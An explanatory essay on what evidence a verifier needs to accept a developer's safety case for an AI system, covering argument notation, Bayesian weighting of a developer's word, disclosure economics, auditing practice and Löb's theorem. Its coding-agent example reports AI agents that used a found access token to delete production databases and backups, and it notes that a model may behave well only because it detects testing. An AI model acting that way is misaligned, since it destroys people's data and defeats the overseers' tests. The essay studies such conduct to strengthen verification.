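# What evidence a verifier needs before accepting a developer's safety case for an AI system

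## What a safety case is and what a verifier has to decide

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer builds the system, writes the case and submits it to a verifier. The verifier must decide whether to accept the case, and does not simply trust the developer. It may be the company's board, an auditor, a regulator or another state. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and weapons for decades. Since 2024, AI companies and governments have taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

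The most common definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online safety manual, reproduces it. A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", and it must show, convincingly, intelligibly and by valid reasoning, that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A verifier therefore accepts a case only for the application and environment it covers. A coding assistant that is safe on an isolated test machine may be unsafe once it has credentials for a company's servers, and a case for the first setting gives no assurance about the second.

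Every safety case has three parts. The claim states the property that the system should have. The evidence is whatever bears on the claim, and the ministry's guidance allows test results, analysis, historical records and expert judgement. The argument explains why this evidence is enough for that claim, usually by dividing the claim into subclaims until each is narrow enough for evidence to bear on it directly. The argument separates a safety case from a folder of test reports. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, contrasts safety cases with DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software but give no explicit reason why meeting them is sufficient.

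### Origins

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory there in 1965. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as a move from compliance to goals, in which the regulator sets the goal and the operator, who knows the plant best, chooses and justifies the means. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended much the same for British industry as a whole, on the principle that whoever creates a risk should control it.

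The offshore oil industry kept an older permit system until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases. Barrell, who headed the government's offshore safety division, reported on the draft regulations in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992). British railways adopted safety cases after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988, and from 1994 operators needed one to run trains. In defence, the January 2005 issue of Standard 00-56 moved away from prescribing processes and required suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments, according to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*.

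Early safety cases were long prose narratives. Rushby dates the explicit argument to the late 1970s, when British engineers were considering an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system and found they had no good way to fit computers into their safety case. Prose cases were still hard to follow in 1995, when three researchers reported that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the argument.

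In 2024 Clymer and colleagues brought the method to frontier AI, citing its use in six British industries. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, then worked out how companies and regulators might use it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, adopted the ministry's definition and began to sketch cases for models more advanced than any that existed, while conceding that nobody could yet write a full one. Some safety engineers think AI safety cases leave out much of the traditional method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that a traditional case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system is scrapped, whereas most AI cases justify a finished model at release. A developer that starts so late can show tests of the model but has little record of what it did to make the model safe.

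### A coding agent and a production database

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent, an AI model that writes software and runs commands on a customer's computers. The customer keeps its production data, meaning its live business records, separate from a staging environment where programmers try out changes. The developer claims that the agent will not delete production data while working on programming tasks in the staging environment.

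AI agents have destroyed production databases. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, erased the firm's production database and the backups stored on the same volume. The agent had been doing a routine staging task when, according to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), it met a credential mismatch, searched the code and found an access token, a string of characters that works as a key, in an unrelated file. Three months later, Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) described an agent that mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, only part of which could be restored from backups. Antipov drew a lesson about the danger of unrestricted access rights.

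The developer argues that the customer's hosting provider carries out a deletion only when the request includes a valid token, and that the agent can send either the token the customer issued to it or another token it has found. The agent therefore cannot delete production data if its own token does not permit this and it never uses another. Each of these two conditions is a subclaim that needs evidence.

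| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent's own token cannot delete production data. | The hosting provider's record of what the token permits; a log of 200 deletion requests that the developer sent with this token to a copy of the production system, and that the provider refused every time. |
| The agent never uses any other token. | A log of 1,000 staging tasks in which the developer had planted working tokens in unrelated files and the agent used none; a report by a hired team that spent two weeks trying to make the agent use one, and failed. |

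The subclaim about other tokens was false for the PocketOS agent. The agent in Antipov's report appears to have had too much access from the start, which would make the subclaim about its own token false.

Engineers usually draw such an argument as a diagram, in one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from the London firm Adelard. In CAE, the developer would put the top claim above an argument node, the two subclaims below that node, and the evidence at the bottom. The assumption that every deletion needs a token would go into a "side-warrant", which states the conditions under which the argument step holds. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) was developed at the University of York in the 1990s, and its reference text is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, claims are "goals", argument steps are "strategies" and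 evidence is "solutions". GSN also has nodes for assumptions, justifications and context, such as the restriction to staging work.

In ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, the ministry treats GSN and claim trees as similar techniques, and for most purposes the choice between GSN and CAE matters little. One difference that does affect a verifier is that GSN lets an author connect a goal directly to its subgoals and leave out the strategy. Adelard considers this permissible when the approach is straightforward or the audience understands it well. Rushby worries that each reader may then supply a different reason for the step. In the coding-agent case, leaving out the strategy would also leave out the assumption about tokens, which is false if the provider also accepts deletions from a browser window where a programmer is already logged in.

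### Three questions about the case

A verifier who receives a safety case has to decide whether the evidence is real, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is the right one.

A verifier has to establish that the developer ran the 1,000 tasks on the model it will ship, and that the log includes every run. A log is a text file that anyone can write, and even honest people can pass on bad records. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, in The Verge, advised readers to treat the details of that incident with caution because some of them came from the chatbot's own account. To check the evidence, a verifier can watch the trial, repeat it, or get the permission record from the hosting provider instead of the developer.

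Genuine evidence may still support a claim only weakly. The 1,000 tasks may have been easier than customers' real work. The model may have left the planted tokens alone because it could tell that it was being tested (evaluation awareness). The hired team's failure is useful evidence only if the team was skilled and had a reason to try hard, so AISI wants a separate argument that any such search was reliable. Permission records also need interpretation. PocketOS, for example, had not realised that the token its agent found would allow a deletion. The verifier has to weigh the evidence for each subclaim and also check that the subclaims together imply the top claim. Rushby treats these as separate jobs that call for different methods.

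Even if every log is genuine and every step holds, the agent could still overwrite the customer's records with blanks, or post them on the internet, without deleting anything. If "production data" does not include backups, the claim does not cover half of what PocketOS lost. The words "will not" are also a problem, because no number of trials can show that an event has no chance of happening. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case treats a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. Aviation suggests how much the choice of claim matters. Rushby, writing in 2015, knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, but of several they had traced to faulty software requirements. The ministry accordingly expects evidence that a system meets its safety requirements and that those requirements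 are valid.

### What the developer knows and stands to gain

The verifier knows only what is in the submission. The developer of the coding agent also knows how many trials it ran before the one in the log, which tasks it dropped as unfair, and what its engineers say to one another about the model. This gap is wide for frontier AI. Buhl and colleagues point out that expertise is concentrated in a few companies, that those companies learn about their models first, and that some of what they know is hard to convey even when the law requires them to share it.

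The main reason for having the developer write the safety case is that it understands the system best and can choose the tests that suit it. But approval is also worth money to the developer. In industries that license plants on the basis of a safety case, an operator cannot open a plant until the case is accepted, and an AI company that waits for approval loses sales to competitors that do not. Even an honest developer can produce a case that is too favourable, because people who hope that a system is safe tend to look for signs that it is. Rushby counts this confirmation bias among the chief problems in judging a case. This is a reason for the convention, which Buhl and colleagues adopt, of treating a system as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

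### Two errors, soundness and completeness

Any rule for accepting safety cases can lead the verifier to accept an unsafe system or reject a safe one. The verifier can eliminate either error by always rejecting or always accepting, so a rule is useful only if it limits both errors.

Computer scientists use the terms soundness and completeness for two properties that a verifier's decision rule should have. Suppose the rule takes a claim *x* and evidence *e*, and returns "accept" or "reject". The rule is sound if, for every false *x* and every *e* that a developer might submit, the probability of acceptance is zero or at most some small stated number ε. It is complete if, for every true *x*, there is some *e* that the rule accepts.

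The phrase "every *e* that a developer might submit" matters most because the developer may be able to select the evidence. For example, a verifier might accept the subclaim about other tokens if the log shows 1,000 tasks without misuse. If the tasks are independent, an agent that misuses a found token once in 2,000 tasks on average would pass this trial with probability 0.9995 to the power of 1,000, or about 61 per cent. If the developer may run the whole trial three times and submit the best log, the probability rises to about 94 per cent, which makes an already weak rule nearly worthless.

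A verifier can easily make a rule incomplete by demanding too much evidence. If the rule requires a mathematical proof that the model will never use a stray token, and no one can produce such a proof, it rejects every safe agent along with the unsafe ones. Even a complete rule will reject some safe systems, because the evidence it requires may exist in principle but be too expensive to collect. Soundness applies only to the claim as written, so a perfectly sound rule can accept a true claim about deletion even if the agent leaks the whole database.

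A verifier should be stricter when the potential harm is worse. Certification authorities require failures to be less likely as their consequences get worse, and DO-178C drops or relaxes objectives for less critical software. A verifier can also accept a case for a narrower use. The ministry calls such limits "caveats" and tells its projects to work out beforehand how they will enforce them. For the coding agent, a caveat might restrict sales to customers who keep backups with a separate provider.

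### Who the verifier is

Buhl and colleagues describe a three-stage process in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker acts on it. The reviewer and the decision-maker are sometimes the same body.

A company's board has the best access to evidence, since it can order another 10,000 trials or question the engineers. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, expect decisions inside companies to be the main use of safety cases for now. But the board is also responsible for the company's revenue, which suffers immediately if it rejects a safe product, while the harm from accepting an unsafe one may fall on people outside the company. A paid auditor is less tied to that revenue, but sees only what its contract allows and may want the developer's business again next year.

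Regulators can have legal powers to demand documents and refuse permission, though the law varies in how much checking it requires of them. They tend to lack staff who know the technology as well as the developer does. Their decisions also rest on judgement. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, supports its inspectors' judgement with guidance on claims, arguments and evidence. Buhl and colleagues warn that where review is subjective, inadequate cases will sometimes pass.

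A rival state is the verifier in the hardest position. Suppose that two governments agree not to deploy models with some dangerous ability, and one has to convince the other that its newest model lacks that ability. The verifying state has strong reason to suspect that the logs are false, and it has no court to complain to. The developing state cannot hand over the model for inspection without giving away the technology, and it may suspect that the other side will reject a good case to slow it down. Evidence that would satisfy a board, such as a meeting with the engineers who ran the trials, would do very little to convince a rival state.

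## Accepting a developer's word that a safe argument exists

A developer that will not hand over its model or its logs can still offer its word. Suppose the maker of the coding agent writes to the verifier that its engineers have a complete argument that the agent will not delete production data, but that the argument is confidential. The verifier can check nothing in the letter, so it is a bare assertion, even though it seems to offer more than a plain claim of safety because it refers to the engineers' work.

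It is easy to run together three statements:

- "The system is safe."
- "An argument for its safety exists."
- "Here is the argument."

A developer that claims to have a safety argument may have a good one, have a flawed one, or be lying, and a verifier can tell which only by reading the argument. In the coding-agent case, the verifier would have to see the assumption that every deletion needs a token before asking whether it is true, and the developer may never have considered that question.

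### The value of an assertion

The verifier can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change their mind. They multiply their initial odds that the system is safe by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the system is safe divided by the probability of seeing it if the system is unsafe.

Suppose the verifier starts out 90 per cent confident that the system is safe, or odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that 99 per cent of developers with safe systems would say they have a safety argument, and that 90 per cent of developers with unsafe systems would say the same, some of them sincerely. The developer's word then has a likelihood ratio of 99/90, or 1.1, which raises the odds to 9.9 to 1 and the verifier's confidence to about 90.8 per cent. Now suppose there is a check that 70 per cent of safe systems would pass, but only 1 per cent of unsafe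 ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 70, which would raise the starting odds to 630 to 1 and the verifier's confidence to about 99.8 per cent.

| What the verifier observes | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer asserts that an argument exists | 99% | 90% | 90.8% |
| The developer does not assert it | 1% | 10% | 47.4% |
| The system passes the check | 70% | 1% | 99.8% |
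| The system fails the check | 30% | 99% | 73.2% |

Out of 1,000 such developers, 900 have safe systems and 100 do not. A verifier who accepts everyone's word approves 891 safe systems and 90 unsafe ones. A verifier who requires the check approves 630 safe systems and one unsafe one. The other 270 safe systems fail the check, but all of them, or slightly fewer if some of their developers said nothing, would have been approved on the developer's word.

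These percentages are invented, but an assertion is weak evidence whenever unsafe developers make it almost as often as safe ones. A longer or more confident letter does not help if unsafe developers can write one too, and asking the same developer again mostly produces the same answer. A verifier who starts out more suspicious ends up less confident still. If the verifier starts at 50 per cent confidence, which might be generous between rival states, the assertion raises it to about 52 per cent, whereas the check raises it to almost 99.

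The table also shows that a developer's refusal to make the assertion is much stronger evidence than the assertion itself, because almost anyone with a safe system would be willing to make it.

### Why costless statements carry little information

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither party gains by changing its strategy alone, the sender divides the possible values of what it knows into ranges and in effect reports only which range contains the true value.

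For example, suppose a system's safety is a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and a regulator chooses how widely the developer may sell it, also on a scale from 0 to 100. The regulator wants the permission to match the score. The developer wants it to be 10 points higher, and each party's loss grows with the square of the distance between the permission and what it wants. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer whose system scored 50 would report 60, so the regulator cannot trust them. The developer can credibly report only whether the score is above or below 30. The regulator responds to "below" with 15 and to "above" with 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose system scored exactly 30 would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either report. Developers with lower scores prefer to report "below" and those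 with higher scores prefer "above", so both report honestly. With these preferences, the developer could not credibly report which of three ranges the score falls in. If it wanted 25 points more than the regulator, it could not credibly report anything.

How much a receiver can learn from cheap talk therefore depends on how closely the parties' interests align. The lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2024) describe the two extremes. With common interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, and with directly opposed interests, the receiver does no better than if the message were meaningless. A company's safety team reporting to a board that wants to avoid accidents may be near the first extreme. A developer seeking a licence is usually further from it, since it wants approval whether or not the system is safe. If some form of words made approval more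 likely, safe and unsafe developers would both use it, and the regulator would have no reason to respond to it. Something other than the wording, perhaps conscience or fear of exposure, must therefore deter the 10 per cent of unsafe developers who do not make the assertion in the calculation above.

### Silence when proof would be cheap

The results are very different if a developer can withhold information but cannot lie. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which data to show a decision-maker. In his main example, a salesman may report or conceal each piece of data he has about a product. His reports can be as vague as he likes but must be true, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. If communication costs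 nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman can do no better than disclose everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made a similar argument about sellers who know the quality of their goods.

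Suppose four developers' coding agents misuse stray tokens in 2, 10, 14 and 18 of every 10,000 tasks, and each developer has a record that a verifier could confirm without effort or expense. If all four withheld their records, the verifier would assume each had the average rate, 11. The developers with 2 and 10 would therefore do better by showing theirs. The verifier would then assume 16, the average of the remaining two, so the developer with 14 would also gain by showing its record. Only the developer with 18 would stay silent, and everyone could infer from its silence that it had the worst record.

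This depends on the verifier knowing that the record exists. Suppose that 100 developers, ten of them with unsafe systems, have access to a perfectly accurate test, and that only 60 have run it, including six of the ten. The 54 that passed show their results. The other 46 are silent, and 36 of these have safe systems that they never tested. The verifier cannot tell which of the silent developers failed the test and which never ran it, so it should give each one's system a 78 per cent chance of being safe. If the verifier knew that all 100 had run the test, it would know that any silent developer had failed. A rule that makes developers run a named test and publicly record that they have run it would therefore help a verifier, even if developers could keep the result private.

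Disclosure can also do harm, and Milgrom's result assumes it doesn't. A real safety argument may describe how the model works or how someone might attack it, so a developer with a safe system can have good reason not to publish. That reason is weaker when a regulator offers to read the argument under a duty of secrecy, so refusing such an offer should count against the developer more than refusing to publish.

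### What gives a bare assertion weight

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two extremes of a continuum. Between them, a developer can lie but may face consequences. In the calculation with 1,000 developers, deterrence would have to cut the share of unsafe developers who make the assertion from 90 per cent to 9 for the assertion alone to raise a verifier's confidence from 90 to 99 per cent.

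Legal liability is the most direct deterrent to lying. If an unsafe developer expects to gain 100 million dollars from approval and sees a 5 per cent chance that a court will establish that it lied, it has a financial reason to tell the truth only if the penalty is more than 2 billion dollars. Small penalties achieve little. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a cost of misreporting to the cheap-talk model and finds that, as this cost shrinks, the model approaches one in which talk is free. A developer can also volunteer to compensate customers for any data its agent deletes. This promise costs a developer much less if its agent is safe, so it provides evidence of safety that a letter does not. However, the promise is worth no more than the company's assets, which might cover a lost database but not a catastrophe.

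A developer with a good track record has a reputation to lose. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) notes that economists have long regarded reputations and brand names as private devices that give firms a reason to keep their contracts when no third party can enforce them. This works only if customers find out when a firm has cheated, and if the firm would lose more in future business than it gains by cheating. Customers soon notice if an agent deletes their databases, but they learn very little from years of uneventful use about a failure that might happen once in a century. And a company that expects to lead the market after one dangerous release may not care much about its reputation afterwards.

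Employees can expose a lie that outsiders would miss. If 20 people at the company know that the argument does not exist, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting this, the chance that at least one does so is about 64 per cent. If legal protection against dismissal doubles each person's chance of reporting, the figure rises to about 88 per cent. A company can lower these figures by telling fewer people. The calculation also assumes that employees decide independently, which is unlikely once they have seen a whistleblower punished.

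None of these incentives removes honest error. Some developers of unsafe systems, and their employees, sincerely believe that their argument is good. If more than 9 per cent of unsafe developers believe this and say so, no penalty for lying can raise the verifier's confidence to 99 per cent. Strict liability, where the developer pays for harm whatever it believed, at least gives it a reason to look for its own mistakes.

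### Representations in financial auditing

Financial auditors had to decide how to treat a company's word long before AI regulators did. In auditing, a representation is a formal statement of fact that the audited company makes without independent proof. International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 580 governs written representations. The version published by the FRC, which regulates auditors in Britain, requires auditors to obtain them as necessary information for the audit, but states that they "do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own" about any matter they cover. Even when management supplies reliable representations, the auditor may not do less checking elsewhere. The Irish regulator, IAASA, uses the same wording in *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2022).

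The explanatory material in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* gives the reason auditors must obtain statements from management, even though these are never enough on their own. Management has to state that it has met its responsibility for the accounts, given the auditor all relevant information and recorded every transaction. An auditor cannot judge these matters from other evidence alone. For example, invoices can show that recorded sales took place, but not that there were no other sales. If management refuses to make these statements, or if the auditor concludes that they are unreliable, the auditor cannot obtain sufficient evidence and has to decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

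The same division suits a safety case. The verifier of the coding agent can repeat some of the 1,000 trials, but it may never be able to rule out another trial that the developer ran and deleted. It can ask a named executive to sign a statement that the log includes every run and that the developer knows of no contrary results. The signature makes a lie easier to punish later, and a refusal to sign would be informative, as in the table above. The verifier should not repeat fewer trials because it has a signature. A signed answer can also be wrong, and Anthropic has had to correct one of its own answers on a safety checklist.

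### Löb's theorem

Mathematical logic also distinguishes between having an argument and knowing that one exists. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A proof in a formal system is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A short computer program can check a proof.

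A proof is a string of symbols, so logicians can code it as a number. A system that includes arithmetic can then express statements about its own proofs. Let T be such a system, and let □P stand for "there is a proof of P in T". The three statements about safety have exact counterparts here. P is the claim, □P is the claim that an argument for it exists, and a list of lines ending in P is the argument.

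Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, states that if T proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true"), then T already proves P. A consistent T therefore cannot prove □P → P for every sentence P. Doing so would amount to T proving its own soundness, the property of never proving a false statement.

The proof uses three facts about provability. First, if T proves A, then T also proves □A. Second, T proves that if A → B and A are both provable, then B is provable. Third, T proves □A → □□A, which says that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable. The proof also uses Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences to obtain a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

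1. T proves L → (□L → P), which is half of the equivalence.
2. By the first two facts, T proves □L → (□□L → □P).
3. By the third fact, T proves □L → □□L. Together with step 2, this gives □L → □P.
4. Now suppose that T proves □P → P. With step 3, T proves □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By the first fact, T therefore proves □L.
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves P.

If P is a false statement such as 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T is consistent, since it rules out a proof of 0 = 1. A system that proves its own consistency therefore also proves 0 = 1. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, points out that this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

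Löb's theorem still allows T to use a proof of P that someone supplies. T can derive each line in turn and reach P without a general principle about provability. A consistent system can therefore accept every correct proof it receives, even if it cannot prove that all provable sentences are true.

### Tiling agents

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies this to an AI system that builds or rewrites other AI systems. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that would approve building very similar agents with the same goals, which would approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. They found that the most straightforward design runs into what they called the Löbian obstacle.

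Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in system T, that the action will achieve a goal G. It is considering whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule and also reasons in T. The agent can prove that the successor will take only actions that T proves will achieve G. To approve the successor, however, the agent must conclude that those actions will in fact achieve G, which requires inferring "true" from "provable in T" for every action the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, T allows that inference only for actions that T can already prove will achieve G. The agent would have to find those proofs itself, in advance, which would defeat the purpose of building a successor to find better actions than it could.

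Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives a simpler case. A machine builds an assistant that only proves theorems in the machine's own system. The assistant reports that it has proved a sentence that would permit the machine to act. Even though the machine can establish that the assistant reasons correctly within the system, it cannot conclude from the report that the sentence is true. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line. In a variant without the assistant, the machine has a short proof that a long proof exists. If the long proof cannot feasibly be written out, the machine can never act on it.

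Requiring the successor to submit a proof with each action avoids the obstacle, which is why the obstacle matters less to a verifier who examines one finished system at a time. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were concerned with approval in advance, where the first agent must endorse all of the successor's decisions before the successor makes them.

Another remedy is to let the first agent reason in a stronger system, which adds to T the axiom that whatever T proves is true. That agent can approve a successor that reasons in T, but the successor can approve only agents that reason in a weaker system, so each generation has less deductive power than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents that avoid this decline, but they conceded that their technical methods only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. Weaver found the constructions clever but thought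 they had "a nonstandard flavor" that was probably unavoidable.

### Replies to the obstacle

Weaver proposed letting a machine act on "P is assertible" whenever it could have acted on P. "Assertible" is a new predicate meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for a sentence. The axioms he added let the machine go from P to "P is assertible" but not back, and the enlarged system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. He had first considered using "P is provable" instead. That handles the assistant, but not a machine that proves "either P is true or P is provable", since the machine may be unable to prove either half separately.

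That lets the machine use its assistant's report, but only because its designers have assumed that the original axioms are true. Weaver shows that if the original system is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the enlarged system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, even though it remains consistent. He also grants that delegation is much harder if the second agent may act instead of only proving theorems, and one of his suggestions is to forbid it to act.

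Other work replaces proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time. If it learns that it will later consider a sentence more than 95 per cent likely, it now gives the sentence a probability of roughly 95 per cent or more, even if it had thought the sentence unlikely. The condition has to be slightly imprecise, because otherwise it would fail for some sentences about the reasoner's exact future probabilities. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares this kind of reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received results without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably begin to believe the rest, including some whose proofs would be too long for him to check. Like trust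 based on a track record, this depends on Hardy having checked some of the results. According to the paper, the reasoner's guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and it uses its resources inefficiently.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) comes closest to addressing how much a developer's word should count as evidence. It discusses whether learning that a heuristic argument exists, meaning one that makes a conclusion plausible without proving it, should itself be persuasive. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, because a reasoner can treat the existence of an argument as some reason to believe the conclusion without asserting that the conclusion is true whenever an argument exists.

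But the same paper shows that this can fail badly when an interested party selects the arguments. If 10,000 terms are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their sum will usually be within a couple of hundred of zero. Someone who reveals only the positive terms, one at a time, can push a naive estimate up to about 5,000. In some infinite sums the estimate never settles, and letting two opponents take turns revealing terms does not solve the problem. The paper concludes that a reasoner facing untrusted arguments also needs beliefs about how they were chosen. The developer that ran its trial three times and submitted the best log posed the same problem.

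Work on the obstacle continues. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-reference, and offers two replacements that remain consistent. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies systems that modify themselves only after verification. It identifies a gap that a better proxy for the objective cannot close by itself, and avoids this gap by restricting the system to bounded evaluation and a finite set of proposed changes.

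Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other if they have enough information about each other. *Math for AI safety* describes a program called FairBot, which plays a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual betrayal. FairBot reads the other player's source code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with it. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let P be the sentence "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, each program finds a proof and cooperates, so P is true. This proves □P → P, so by Löb's theorem P is provable and both cooperate. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is high enough. Both results require each program to have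 the other's complete source code, which is far more than a verifier gets from a confidential argument.

### From formal systems to companies

Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about itself, so it does not show that regulators must never take a company's word. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Standard set theory, for example, proves that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true, so a verifier who reasons in set theory and knows that P has a proof in Peano arithmetic can conclude P without seeing the proof. Human verifiers, moreover, are not formal systems. Most mathematicians are confident that arithmetic is consistent, and a regulator who settles for 99.8 per cent confidence does not need a deductive guarantee.

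The difficulties also have different causes. Weaver's machine cannot use its assistant's report even though the assistant never lies or makes a mistake. A regulator could use a report from a company that reliable, but it asks to see the argument because companies do lie and make mistakes, and because an unsafe developer can write the same letter as a safe one. The case against relying on a developer's word therefore rests on incentives and error rates and does not depend on Löb's theorem.

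A verifier can sometimes confirm that an argument exists without reading it. If the claim is mathematical and the proof is formal, the developer can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic protocol that convinces a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The statement can be "I have a proof of P that this checking program accepts". A developer without such a proof could easily write a letter claiming to have one, but would have only a tiny chance of passing the protocol.

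## How reviewers judge a structured safety argument

If a developer hands over its argument, the verifier has to decide whether the argument justifies its conclusion. Just reading it for mistakes is unreliable, because each step of a well-written case looks reasonable and the text doesn't show what the writer left out. Safety engineers have therefore developed procedures that specify what a reviewer should check and in what order.

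The most detailed of these is Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have been developing since 2020. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes four assessments. The reviewer checks that the argument is logically sound, searches for reasons to doubt it, judges the risk from any remaining doubts and, where useful, estimates how probable the conclusion is. Bloomfield and Rushby designed the method for conventional systems such as flight controls and reactor protection, and wrote mainly for developers, but a verifier can make the same assessments.

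### Logical soundness

In many safety cases, the subclaims make the claim above them likely without guaranteeing it. Assurance 2.0 requires that the subclaims, if all true, guarantee the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby reason that a step whose subclaims only "strongly suggest" its conclusion is either fallacious or missing a subclaim, and that the gap may hide a safety flaw.

The two subclaims about the coding agent fail this test unless the developer adds the assumption that every deletion needs a token. Assurance 2.0 calls such an assumption a side-claim (a "side-warrant" in CAE), and a reviewer can investigate it like any other claim.

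Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. (A verifier's decision rule is sound in a different sense, which is that it never accepts a false claim.) Assurance 2.0 makes validity easy to check by allowing only five kinds of step, such as dividing a claim into parts or replacing a vague claim with a precise one. A program can then confirm that the argument's diagram is connected, that it has a single top claim, and that every branch ends in evidence or a declared assumption. To check soundness, a person has to read the written justification for each step and decide whether to believe it.

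### The weight of evidence

Assurance 2.0 separates what a developer measured from what it wants to conclude. The log of 1,000 staging tasks supports the measured claim that the agent used none of the planted tokens in those tasks. The useful claim is that the agent never uses any token but its own. To infer the useful claim from the measured one, the developer needs a theory of why the trial represents customers' work and why the agent would behave the same way outside the trial.

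Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger with a story from the Second World War. American bombers came back with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to support putting more armour on the fuselage. But the data came only from planes that had survived, and the statistician Abraham Wald inferred that planes hit heavily in the engines had not come back, so the engines needed the armour.

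To judge how strongly evidence supports a useful claim, reviewers can use a confirmation measure. Let C be the claim, E the evidence, P(C) the reviewer's confidence in the claim beforehand and P(C | E) their confidence after seeing the evidence. Two such measures, named after the economist John Maynard Keynes and the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, are:

- Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]
- Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

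Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the quantity that made a developer's letter such weak evidence. Both measures are zero when the evidence is irrelevant. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an expert's confidence in a claim rises from 50 per cent (neutral) to 90 per cent. In base 10, the Keynes measure is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". The table compares this with the results for the letter and the check from the calculation about 1,000 developers.

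| Evidence | Confidence before | Confidence after | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's letter | 90% | 90.8% | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| A pass in the check | 90% | 99.8% | 0.045 | 1.85 |
| The expert's evidence | 50% | 90% | 0.26 | 0.95 |

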